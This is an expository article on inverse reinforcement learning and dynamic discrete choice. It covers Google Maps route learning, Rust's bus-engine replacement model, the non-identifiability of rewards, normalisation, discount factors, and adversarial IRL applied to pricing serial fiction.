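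4. Add up the features over the expected visits, subtract the total from the recorded average, and move the weights in the direction of the difference. Repeat until the two agree.

Suppose a commuter can take a toll bridge in 20 minutes or a free road in 30, and she takes the bridge on 73 mornings out of 100. With all weights at zero, the model predicts an average of 25 minutes and 0.5 tolls per trip, but her logged trips average 22.7 minutes and 0.73 tolls. Because she spends fewer minutes and pays more tolls than predicted, the algorithm gives minutes a negative weight and tolls a small positive one, as if she slightly liked paying them. The weights settle at about −0.099 per minute and +0.01 per toll, which fits the log perfectly.

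A second trip corrects this. If the bridge saves her only 5 minutes on the way to the dentist and she takes it half the time, the only weights that fit both trips are −0.2 per minute and −1 per toll. A log of many different trips can therefore distinguish between preferences that fit a single commute equally well.

Earlier probabilistic methods applied softmax at each turn, assuming that the driver would take the best route afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. The earlier methods give those two a probability of 25% each and the other 50%, while maximum entropy gives all three the same probability. This may not be an improvement if the two routes differ by only one block, because drivers may regard them as a single option. Tran and colleagues review several corrections that transport researchers use for overlapping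 routes.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the reward weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, and 53.0% of trips matched over at least 90% of their distance. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.4% and 43.1% on the same measures. The best earlier IRL method reached 77.7% and 50.8%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning weights, and a smaller part came from using maximum entropy.

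### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a road graph with 200 million states, the largest published use of IRL on ordinary behaviour. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from the same two weeks and split by date. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. They removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long.

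The algorithm has to repeat its backward and forward passes for each destination whenever the weights change, which is too slow on a graph of this size. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also compressed the graph in two ways. Their software gave every segment as much memory as the segment with the most exits needed, so they split segments with many exits into several with fewer. They also merged each segment that had only one exit with the next, since the driver had nothing to decide there. On a test graph, the two steps made training 2.7 times as fast and left accuracy unchanged.

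The paper's new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), saves more time by planning less carefully far from the driver. It first finds the best route to the destination from every place with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search that takes little compute. It then applies the softmax calculation of step 2 $H$ times. The simulated driver chooses among all routes for the first $H$ turns and follows the single best route after that.

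Several older methods are special cases. With $H=0$ the driver always takes the best route, as in maximum margin planning. With $H=1$ only the next turn is random, as in a common form of Bayesian IRL. With unlimited $H$ the method is maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues got the most accurate routes with $H=10$, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan like this, weighing nearby options closely and approximating the rest, but the small difference in accuracy is weak support for that hypothesis.

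A limited horizon also keeps $Z$, the total weight of all routes, from becoming infinite. Suppose each extra block doubles the number of possible routes. With a reward of −1 per block, a route's weight falls by a factor of 2.7 with each block, so long routes add little to $Z$. With a reward of −0.5, the factor is only 1.65, so endless detours outweigh all the sensible routes and $Z$ is infinite. Barnes and colleagues proved exactly when this happens and found that maximum entropy training became unstable when rewards got close to zero.

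Some other shortcuts failed. A standard routine for finding eigenvectors was too imprecise far from the destination, and solving the forward pass in one step helped only on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes. Barnes and colleagues also rejected learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps offers, because the route the driver took was often not among them.

### What improved by 16 to 24%

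In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) reports the main result as the relative increase in the share of trips that exactly match the suggested route. The baseline, which was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide. Routes from the learned reward function matched 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The fastest route without penalties matched 38.9%.

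The 24% gain is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, where matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The paper reports it only for nine test cities and their surroundings, because two-wheeler data were not available worldwide, although Barnes calls this gain global too. The gain for cars ranged from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

Exact match is a strict test because a route that differs by one turn in a hundred counts as a failure. Barnes and colleagues also measured overlap, the number of links the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either. The worldwide improvement for cars was smaller by that measure, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

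The nine test areas show where the gain came from. All the learned models below use RHIP:

| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate number for every link in the graph | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate numbers together | 360 million | 50.3% |

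With the last reward model, maximum entropy IRL reached 50.1% accuracy, only 0.23 percentage points below RHIP, and the difference was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. RHIP's main advantage is speed. The large gain in accuracy came from giving every link its own reward parameter.

The rewards learned for individual links are hard to interpret as preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map data listed a road as private because it had a large gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers used the road regularly. The model learned to give the road a high reward, which improved the directions by compensating for the map's error, but this doesn't show that drivers prefer gated roads. A high reward for a link can reflect anything that makes drivers use it more than its recorded features predict.

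### Why roads suit the method

A turn nearly always leads where the map shows. This matters because the original form of maximum entropy IRL is biased when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole rollouts favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, because that entropy includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, includes only the randomness in the person's choices. The two versions are equivalent when every action has only one possible outcome.

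The map also contains the routes that drivers did not take. Hartert, Barnes and Abueg (2021), in *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier description of Google's approach, point out that a learner cannot learn whether people avoid tolls if its list of alternatives contains no toll roads. A road graph includes every alternative route, but does not show which ones a driver knew about.

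The trips also cover the road network well. At about 100 segments per trip, 110 million trips make roughly 11 billion visits, an average of 55 for each state in the graph. These visits must be very unevenly distributed, with most on main roads. On quiet roads, the learned reward relies on features shared with busier roads, because training penalises segment-specific parameters that do not improve the fit.

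A planner can also use the reward function to find routes to destinations that no recorded driver visited. The function needs one reward for each turn, or 600 million for 200 million road segments with three exits each. Storing turn probabilities separately for each destination would take 200 million times as many entries. Because the planner returns a complete route to the destination, it avoids the compounding error of behavioural cloning.

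Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, tested a model on taxi data from Shanghai. Its reward function can depend on the destination, since a driver may care about different things near the end of a trip. The model predicted routes better than conventional choice models and behaviour cloning, including routes to destinations absent from training. All the trips were on the same road network, so the test does not show how well the model would predict routes if the network changed.

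The Google study's validation trips came from the same two weeks, roads and app as its training trips, so there was little covariate shift to overcome. When Barnes and colleagues used a reward model from one region to predict routes in another, accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in the quality of map data, or in what a label such as "local road" means from country to country, could have the same effect. Tran and colleagues find little evidence so far on how learned rewards perform across networks or after real interventions such as a toll or a closure.

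### Routes the app may have suggested

Hartert and colleagues justify learning from drivers on the grounds that users, in aggregate, tend to choose optimal routes. Exact matching relies on the same principle in testing, because it counts whatever route the driver took as correct. This is reasonable if drivers chose their own routes.

Barnes and colleagues state that the trips came from "active navigation mode". According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, the app starts collecting data for turn-by-turn navigation shortly after the user taps Start, so many of the recorded drivers were probably receiving directions as they drove. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful data cleaning, the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. They attribute this to noisy and suboptimal routes and do not discuss the influence of the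 app's suggestions.

The effect of that influence has to be inferred, but it could be large. Suppose the app always suggests the motorway and 40% of drivers follow the suggestion. The rest decide for themselves, and 30% of them choose the motorway, so the motorway appears in 58% of all trips. With $\mu=1$, a softmax model fitted to all the trips gives the motorway a value 0.32 above the alternative, while the same model fitted only to drivers who decided for themselves puts it 0.85 below.

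The results suggest that drivers did not simply follow the app's suggestions, since the baseline, which resembles an ordinary route planner, matched fewer than half of the trips. This evidence is indirect because the study used travel times predicted from past traffic, and the live app may have suggested different routes. If many drivers did follow suggestions close to the baseline, those trips count as successes for the baseline, and the comparison understates the improvement. The learned rewards would still be biased towards the old suggestions. Once the new reward function produces the directions, the comparison favours the new function, and a rising match rate may partly mean that drivers are following its directions. Barnes reports improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

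The log may also over-represent trips on unfamiliar routes, because people who know the way have less reason to turn on navigation. A commuter's daily route, where her preferences are most settled, may therefore be missing. Tran and colleagues list selection by a platform among the things a learned reward may capture instead of a stable preference.

In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) study the problem from the perspective of a planner directing an evacuation. In their basic model, a traveller takes either the recommended route or a default one, the shortest on empty roads. When the two are the same, the planner cannot tell whether the traveller meant to comply, so only recommendations that differ from the default reveal anything about compliance. Navigation logs have the same ambiguity, because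 a driver on the fastest road may have chosen it or merely accepted the app's suggestion.

Recording the suggested route alongside the chosen one would help, especially if the app sometimes varied its suggestions at random. The analyst would still need data on which routes drivers take when they refuse a suggestion. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) estimates how likely a driver is to accept a recommendation, but its training data do not show which route a driver takes after refusing, so it assumes that the others are all equally likely. If a driver has five routes and accepts the recommended one 60% of the time, each of the other four gets a probability of 10%, even if one is much longer or more expensive.

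## A manager's record of replacing bus engines

Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided for himself when each bus got a new engine, whereas drivers using a navigation app may simply have followed its advice. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used the record of Zurcher's choices to work out what costs he must have had in mind. Rust, who later wrote the survey with Rawat, admitted that few people would take much interest in Zurcher or his engines. But they offered a simple case for trying out a method, and the study became a standard example in dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL.

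The record covers 104 buses over about ten years. For each bus and month, it gives the odometer reading and whether Zurcher replaced the engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust sorted into 90 classes of 5,000 miles. Zurcher could keep the engine and pay running costs that rose with mileage, or pay for a replacement and reset the mileage to zero. Running costs here include passengers' annoyance at breakdowns, which does not appear in the accounts.

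If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same cutoff mileage. Shum, in *Lecture notes*, points out that such a rule cannot explain why Zurcher would replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also reacted to factors missing from the record.

Rust's estimates are in units of the noise scale $\mu$. For 37 buses of one 1975 model, replacing an engine cost 10.1 units, and the monthly running cost rose by 0.0023 units for every 5,000 miles. An engine with 200,000 miles on it therefore cost about 0.09 units a month more to run than a new one. At that rate, the savings would take more than nine years to cover the cost of a replacement, so under these estimates the manager looked far ahead.

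Rust wanted to know how many engines the company would buy if their price changed. A cloned policy could not predict this, but an analyst who has estimated the costs can change the price and solve Zurcher's problem again. Rust's fitting method, the nested fixed point algorithm, also solves the problem repeatedly. An inner loop finds the best policy for trial costs, and an outer loop adjusts the costs until the resulting policy makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

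### Two routes to the same probabilities

In Rust's model, Zurcher sees a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ for each action every month. A strange noise from the engine might favour replacing it, and a shortage of mechanics might favour keeping it. He picks the action with the largest sum of value and shock, $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent across actions and months and follow the type-1 extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best option is then

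$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)]=\mu\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\mu},$$

and the probability of each action is given by the softmax formula.

Maximum entropy IRL has no shocks. The person chooses the probabilities directly and gets a bonus for spreading them out, so that in each state she maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\mu\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so $Q(s,a)-\mu\log\pi(a)$ is the same for every action. This makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\mu}$, which is softmax again. Putting these probabilities back into the expression gives the same $V(s)$ as in Rust's model. Both models then use $V$ to calculate the value of earlier actions,

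$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. They therefore agree in every state, however long the problem.

The bonus equals the average shock of the chosen option. Rawat and Rust show that when a person picks an option that has probability $\pi$, its shock averages $-\mu\log\pi$. Suppose $\mu=1$ for the commuter who uses the toll bridge on 73% of mornings. On those mornings, the bridge's shock averages 0.31. On the other 27%, the free road's shock averages 1.31, because it takes a larger shock to send her that way. The average over all mornings is 0.58, which is the entropy of a 73–27 split.

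So no record of situations and actions can show which model is right, but the choice between them still matters for judging whether a change leaves someone better off.

### Many rewards for one record

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

$$\mu\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

Even an infinitely long log determines only the differences in value between actions in the same state. Zurcher's record has 90 mileage classes and two actions, so an analyst must infer 180 rewards from only 90 independent choice probabilities.

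The rewards that fit equally well have a simple form. Let $h$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

This adds the discounted expected value of $h$ in the next state and subtracts its value in the present one. Over a long rollout, the value added on entering each state cancels the value subtracted on leaving it, so only $-h(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The person can't change that amount, so her behaviour is the same under $r$ and $r_h$. Conversely, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, every reward function that produces the same softmax behaviour has this form, given the discount factor and the dynamics.

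For example, suppose a person reaches a fork where the left road leads to a reward of 1 and the right road to a reward of 0. The turn itself earns 0 either way, $\mu$ is 1, and the trip is too short for discounting to matter. Under softmax, the person goes left 73% of the time. Now let $h$ be 1.31 at the fork, 1 at the left-hand end and 0 at the right-hand end. The reward for turning left becomes $0+1-1.31=-0.31$, and the reward for turning right $0+0-1.31=-1.31$. At the left-hand end, the reward becomes $1-1=0$.

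| | Turning left | Turning right | Left-hand end | Right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted reward | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | 0 |

Turning left is still better by 1, so the fitted reward also predicts that the person goes left 73% of the time. Suppose someone then swaps the two destinations. The person wants what used to be on the left, so she now goes right 73% of the time. The fitted reward depends only on which way she turns, so it still predicts that she goes left 73% of the time. The mistake would show up in data from after the swap, but not in any amount of data from before it.

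### Choosing a reward by assumption

Economists usually pick one reward function from the class by normalisation, which means assuming the reward of one action in each state, often zero for doing nothing. This supplies the one missing number per state. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general version, in which the analyst assumes the average reward of some known reference policy in each state. A reference policy that always takes the same action gives the usual normalisation, while one that chooses uniformly at random fixes the plain average of all the rewards in each state.

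A wrong normalisation fits the log as well as a right one. At the fork, one analyst might assume that turning itself has zero reward, and would correctly conclude that the left-hand destination has a reward of 1. Another might assume that both destinations and the right turn have zero reward, and would conclude that the person enjoys turning left. The second analyst's predictions would be wrong once the destinations moved.

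The same thing can happen with engines. Suppose a new engine costs \$8,000. A used engine sells for \$4,000 when nearly new, loses \$20 of its value with every 1,000 miles, and is worth nothing from 200,000 miles on. An analyst who does not know about the resale market assumes that a replacement costs the same at every mileage, and lets running costs vary freely with mileage. With almost no discounting, the fitted replacement cost is \$4,000, and the gradual loss of resale value appears as a running cost. For an engine replaced at 100,000 miles, the company pays \$8,000 less \$2,000 from the sale. In the analyst's version, it pays \$4,000 plus \$2,000 in extra running costs. Both totals are \$6,000, and they also match each other at every other mileage, so the two versions imply the same decisions.

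The true costs and the analyst's version lead to different predictions when conditions change. If new engines become 10% more expensive and resale prices stay the same, a replacement really costs \$800 more, but only \$400 more in the analyst's version, so the analyst will predict too small a fall in replacements. If the company moves its buses from routes of 3,000 miles a month to routes of 6,000, the loss of resale value on a newer engine doubles from \$60 a month to \$120, but the fitted running cost at each mileage still includes only \$60.

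### Predictions that need no normalisation

Some counterfactual predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the log. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives general conditions for this. In the most common cases, an analyst can check by making the same change to $r$ and $r_h$. If the changed reward functions still differ only by the terms in $h$, they lead to the same behaviour.

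| Change | Do all the rewards that fit agree? |
|---|---|
| An option disappears | Yes |
| One reward rises or falls by a known amount | Yes |
| One reward rises or falls by a known percentage | Not in general |
| Actions lead to different places | Not in general |
| An option with a known reward appears | Not in general |

Removing an option doesn't change the other rewards, and adding 2 to the same entry in both reward functions preserves the difference between them. A percentage change also scales part of the terms in $h$, so they no longer cancel. New dynamics change the expected value of $h$ in the next state, which caused the problem when the destinations moved.

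The fitted reward mispredicts choices when new options are added, because the rewards of those options come from outside the log and do not contain the terms in $h$. Suppose a third road opens at the fork, and the analyst knows it is worth 0.5 in total. Under the true reward, the person takes it 31% of the time. The fitted reward gives 62% because it undervalues both old roads.

A change by a known amount also requires care with units, because Rust's estimates are in units of $\mu$ and the price of an engine is in dollars. An analyst might convert between them by assuming that the estimated replacement cost equals the invoice price. In the resale example, that would equate a true cost of \$4,000 with a bill for \$8,000. A rise of \$800 would then count as only \$400, because the conversion would treat it as a 10% rise in the true cost.

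### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

The fitted rewards at the fork, −0.31 and −1.31, are the natural logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27. With $\mu=1$, the logarithm of the observed policy, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, is always one of the reward functions that explain the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust use this result to warn that a perfect fit does not show that an analyst has found the true reward.

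Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies. The terms in $h$ shift the value of every policy by the same amount, so they cancel when an analyst subtracts one policy's value from another's. At the fork, always going left earns 1 and the person's own policy earns 0.73 on average, a difference of 0.27. Under the log-policy reward, the two policies earn −0.31 and −0.58, and the difference is again 0.27.

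An analyst can therefore clone the observed policy, take its logarithm and use the result as a reward for comparing other policies. The comparison is valid only under the dynamics in the recorded data and the discount factor that the person used. It can include policies that nobody has followed, such as the one the same person would follow with one option removed.

Flexible machine learning methods can estimate the policy without assuming a formula for the reward. But they smooth over details in the data, and this can bias the final answer by more than the sampling error, so that an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow or in the wrong place. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the bias from the log and remove it. For the value of a fixed policy, their estimate is

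$$\hat\psi=\operatorname{avg}\big[\hat V(s_0)\big]+\operatorname{avg}\Big[\hat w(s,a)\big\{\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\big\}+\hat w(s,a)-\hat\rho(s)\Big].$$

The first average, over the starting states, is what an analyst would report without a correction. The second is over all the recorded steps. In it, $\hat r$ is the logarithm of the cloned policy, and $\hat\rho(s)$ is how often the policy under study would visit state $s$, with later visits discounted, relative to how often $s$ appears in the log. The weight $\hat w(s,a)$ is the same ratio for the state-action pair $(s,a)$.

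The part in braces compares the estimated value of an action with what followed it in the log. If the values are right, these differences average zero. The remaining part, $\hat w-\hat\rho$, averages zero if the cloned policy has the right probabilities, so a nonzero average points to an error in the stand-in reward. The analyst fits the estimates on one part of the log and calculates the correction on another. Most of the remaining error then comes from products of two estimation errors, or from their squares. Two errors of 10% might leave a bias of about 1%, so learning methods that converge fairly slowly are good enough.

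Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with four actions and two continuous state variables. With 10,000 rollouts, the uncorrected estimate of a fixed policy's value was off by 0.082 on average, and the corrected one by 0.014. The uncorrected bias was only 0.046 with 2,500 rollouts, so more data did not remove it. For people who adjust their behaviour after losing an option, the correction reduced the size of the bias from 0.064 to 0.009. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. With 10,000 rollouts they did so 97% and 94% of the time for the two cases respectively, but with 2,500 only 94% and 90%.

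They then returned to two older economic studies and replaced the original formulas for the reward with flexible estimates. One study concerns employed people who fell ill and decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Its data come from a 1987 survey and cover 731 illnesses over 5,356 days. With the flexible estimates, if people could not see a doctor in the first three days, the expected number of visits per illness, with later visits discounted, would fall by about 0.22. The original study had also found a substantial fall.

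The other concerns 2,104 couples who chose each year between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. At a discount factor of 0.90, removing the option of sterilisation would change the expected number of births by −0.006 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.006). According to the model, most couples who would have chosen sterilisation would use temporary contraception instead.

In both studies, the estimated value of people's behaviour goes up when they lose an option, by 0.38 for the patients and 0.35 for the couples at a discount factor of 0.90. The calculation counts only the reward function and leaves out the shocks in the economists' model, which are the equivalent of the entropy bonus in IRL. The increases therefore don't show that the restrictions would do people good.

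If the right-hand road at the fork closes, the person always goes left, and her average reward rises from 0.73 to 1. If her right turns were slips, the closure makes her better off by 0.27. But if she used to turn right for reasons nobody recorded, the value of those reasons, which the model represents as shocks, has to be counted too. With the shocks included, the fork was worth 1.31 to her before the closure and is worth 1 after it, so she is worse off by 0.31. The same log is consistent with both conclusions, so the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds.

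### Actions missing from the log

Van der Laan and colleagues assume that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state. Softmax choice never gives an action a probability of zero, but an action may still be missing from a finite log. If 1,000 months of engines with low mileage include no replacements, the usual 95% bound puts the monthly probability of replacement below about 0.3%. With $\mu=1$, keeping the engine is then better by at least 5.8, and the data set no upper limit on the difference. The observed frequency of replacement is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity, which is useless as a reward.

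Rawat and Rust report that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) found that IRL methods which match the expert's rollouts constrain $Q$ only where the expert's behaviour provides data. These methods could give almost any value to an action the expert never took. Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, fits one neural network to $Q(s,a)$ and another to the expected value of the next state. It then computes the reward as $Q$ minus the discounted output of the second network.

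GLADIUS fits $Q$ to the recorded choices and adds a penalty when the values of successive states are inconsistent. This inconsistency is hard to measure without a model of the dynamics. Suppose an action with no immediate reward leads to a state worth 0 or to one worth 2, with equal probability. Its correct value, without discounting, is 1. That value differs by 1 from the outcome in every record, so the average squared gap is 1 even though the estimate is correct. A method that only minimises the squared gap will distort $Q$ to reduce this harmless variation. GLADIUS uses its second network to estimate the variation and subtract it.

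The method still requires the analyst to assume the reward of a normalised action, and the log must show what happens after that action. If the networks can represent the true functions, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ with the number of observations and $1/T$ with the number of training steps. For an action missing from the log, the estimate comes from what the network has learned about similar actions and situations. That may be reasonable for replacing an engine at 60,000 miles when there are records at 90,000, but much less so for a kind of repair that Zurcher never tried.

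### The discount factor and the shape of the shocks

The analyst also has to assume how much the person cares about the future. Rust's estimates for the 37 buses use a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. With a factor of 0, which describes a manager who considers only the current month, the estimated replacement cost falls from 10.1 to 7.6, and the effect of mileage on running costs becomes 31 times as large. At 200,000 miles, an engine costs 2.9 units a month more to run than a new one, compared with 0.09 under Rust's discount factor. If Zurcher is short-sighted, the estimated running costs must be this high to explain why he replaces engines, since nothing else would induce him to. Even with these costs, he would replace an engine at that mileage only about once in 120 months.

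The two versions imply very different costs for running an old engine, but they fit the record almost equally well. Rust concluded that the data "clearly reject" the short-sighted version, based on a test with a p-value of 0.053. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found discrepancies in how Rust and later users had processed the raw data. Correcting them changed the estimates modestly and left the p-values essentially the same. The record is therefore only weak evidence that Zurcher looked ahead.

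The limited evidence about the manager's discount factor depends on assuming that running costs rise linearly with mileage. Abbring and Daljord (2019) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that without such restrictions, an analyst can fit the same choices perfectly with any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, by using a different normalised reward function for each.

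Better evidence about the discount factor comes from something that changes future payoffs without changing present ones. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of students who bought textbooks, in which the expected resale price affected a book's later value but not its current value to the student. If buyers respond strongly to the resale price, they must care about the future. Economists had often assumed that one such comparison was enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that it generally leaves a finite set of possible values, sometimes more than one. It does give a single value in problems like Zurcher's, where one action returns the state to its starting point.

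Some results depend less on the discount factor than others. Van der Laan and colleagues repeated their analysis of the patients with daily discount factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The fall in doctor's visits was 0.23 in all three cases, to two decimal places. The rewards varied much more. Relative to going to work without seeing a doctor, staying at home without seeing one on the first day of illness was worth 0.18, 0.46 or 0.86, depending on the discount factor. An analyst can therefore tolerate doubt about the discount factor when predicting visits, but not when estimating how much people value a day at home.

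Softmax also assumes that the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, which economists adopted largely because it makes the calculations easy. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, measure how far a prediction can move when the shocks have a different distribution. They consider every distribution within a given distance of the assumed one that can still reproduce the observed choices, and report the highest and lowest predictions.

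In their example, a firm decides each year whether to operate in a market where it would have no competitors. A subsidy reduces the cost of entry from 9 to 8.1. Because the cost changes by a known amount, ambiguity about the reward does not affect the prediction. With extreme value shocks, the subsidy raises the probability of entry from 93.6% to 95.0% when demand is high, and from 87.5% to 90.3% when it is medium.

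Some other distributions explain the firm's past behaviour just as well but imply that the subsidy has no effect. When demand is high, the nearest of these is about as far from the assumed distribution as one in which every shock is shifted by a quarter of the subsidy. At a little over twice that distance, some distributions that fit the past behaviour predict that the firm is certain to enter. When demand is medium, none does at any distance. No distribution that fits the past behaviour implies that the subsidy would reduce entry at either level of demand, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

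## Readers of serial fiction under new prices

A reader of serial fiction decides after each chapter whether to keep reading, much as Zurcher decided each month whether to keep an engine. On many platforms the next chapter is locked, and the reader can pay to open it now, wait until it becomes free, or give up on the story. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) inferred readers' reward functions from one platform's log and predicted how readers would behave under other pricing rules.

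In *Selected Abstracts*, Lee describes the log as 15 months of detailed reading and payment records. Readers who pay to continue and readers who wait account for most of the reading and nearly all of the purchases. In the fitted model, free chapters can lead a reader to buy more later, and delays can push readers towards paying. Prices that depend on a chapter's content bring in more money without reducing overall reading.

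### The text as part of the state

In the Zurcher model, the state was a single number, the mileage. In the serial-fiction model, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the state includes the text of the chapter, and neural networks learn how the reward depends on that text. A state with only the chapter's position and price would be much easier to handle, but it would leave out most of what makes people read on.

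Suppose a platform charges for chapters that follow a cliffhanger and leaves the rest free, and 60% of readers continue in both cases. The cliffhangers may be offsetting the effect of the price, but an analyst who has the log without the text could conclude that price makes no difference. Including the text in the state records this confounder. The analyst still needs coverage, meaning some chapters that follow similar endings but differ in price.

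Using the text also makes the transition dynamics hard to write down. Rust could estimate how quickly buses gained mileage, but nobody can list the probabilities of one chapter's text following another's. The method therefore learns directly from recorded steps, each consisting of a chapter, a choice and the chapter that followed. Rawat and Rust point out that this still assumes readers' expectations are right on average. If readers buy a dull chapter because they expected a good one, the model will overestimate how much they like buying it.

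### Telling real behaviour from imitation

Lee and colleagues adapted a method that trains two models against each other. A policy produces simulated behaviour, and a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the log rather than the policy. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce steps that the discriminator rates as real.

The best-known method of this type is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. The policy's reward comes from the discriminator's output, which at its most accurate is

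$$D(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)+d_{\pi}(s,a)},$$

where $d_{\text{log}}$ and $d_\pi$ are the discounted frequencies of a situation and action in the log and in the policy's own rollouts. If a step makes up 3% of the log and 1% of the policy's behaviour, $D$ is 0.75, and the policy learns to take that step more often.

How often readers reach each chapter in the log depends on the transition dynamics as well as on what readers want. Many may have reached chapter 12 only because chapter 11 was easy to get to. GAIL rewards a simulated reader for being at chapter 12 as often as the real readers were, which makes no sense as a target once the transition dynamics have changed. When the policy matches the log, the discriminator $D$ is one half everywhere, so the reward based on it is the same for every action.

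Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn a reward that still works under changed dynamics. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is meant to be the reward. The other two terms, together called the shaping term, have the same form as the terms that made different rewards fit Zurcher's record equally well. When the policy matches the log, $D$ is again one half, which requires $e^f=\pi(a\mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the observed policy, which is seldom the true reward. AIRL is therefore useful only if splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$ separates what the person wants from what the dynamics contributed.

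Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and both the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state. The fork in the road from the last section shows why restricting $g$ helps. The misleading reward there favoured the left turn itself. If $g$ has to be the same for both turns, it cannot represent that reward, and the preference for going left has to come from where the road leads.

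Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained with GAIL failed completely, but with the reward from AIRL, the ant could develop a new crawling gait. The reward only scored the results as the ant learned to move in its altered body, and contained no information about how to crawl.

Serial fiction does not meet the theorem's conditions. A reader pays to continue but not to quit, so the reward depends on the action. When $g$ may depend on the action too, a change in $h$ can offset a change in $g$, so the split is no longer unique.

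### Setting the reward for quitting to zero

Lee and colleagues restored uniqueness with a normalisation. Quitting earns a reward of zero in every state and leads to a final state where $h$ is also zero. For quitting, the formula for $f$ then reduces to $-h(s)$. Since $f$ is also the logarithm of the observed policy,

$$h(s)=-\ln \pi(\text{quit}\mid s).$$

This is the value of being at that point in the story, measured by how rarely people leave. The reward for reading on follows by substitution:

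$$g(s,\text{read})=\ln\frac{\pi(\text{read}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{quit}\mid s)}-\gamma h(s').$$

Suppose 60% of readers pay to open a locked chapter and the other 40% quit. At the end of that chapter 20% quit, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value of having reached the end is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61, which discounting reduces to 1.45. Subtracting this from the log odds of paying, 0.41, gives a $g$ of about −1.04. The chapter alone is therefore not worth its price to readers, and they pay because of what comes later.

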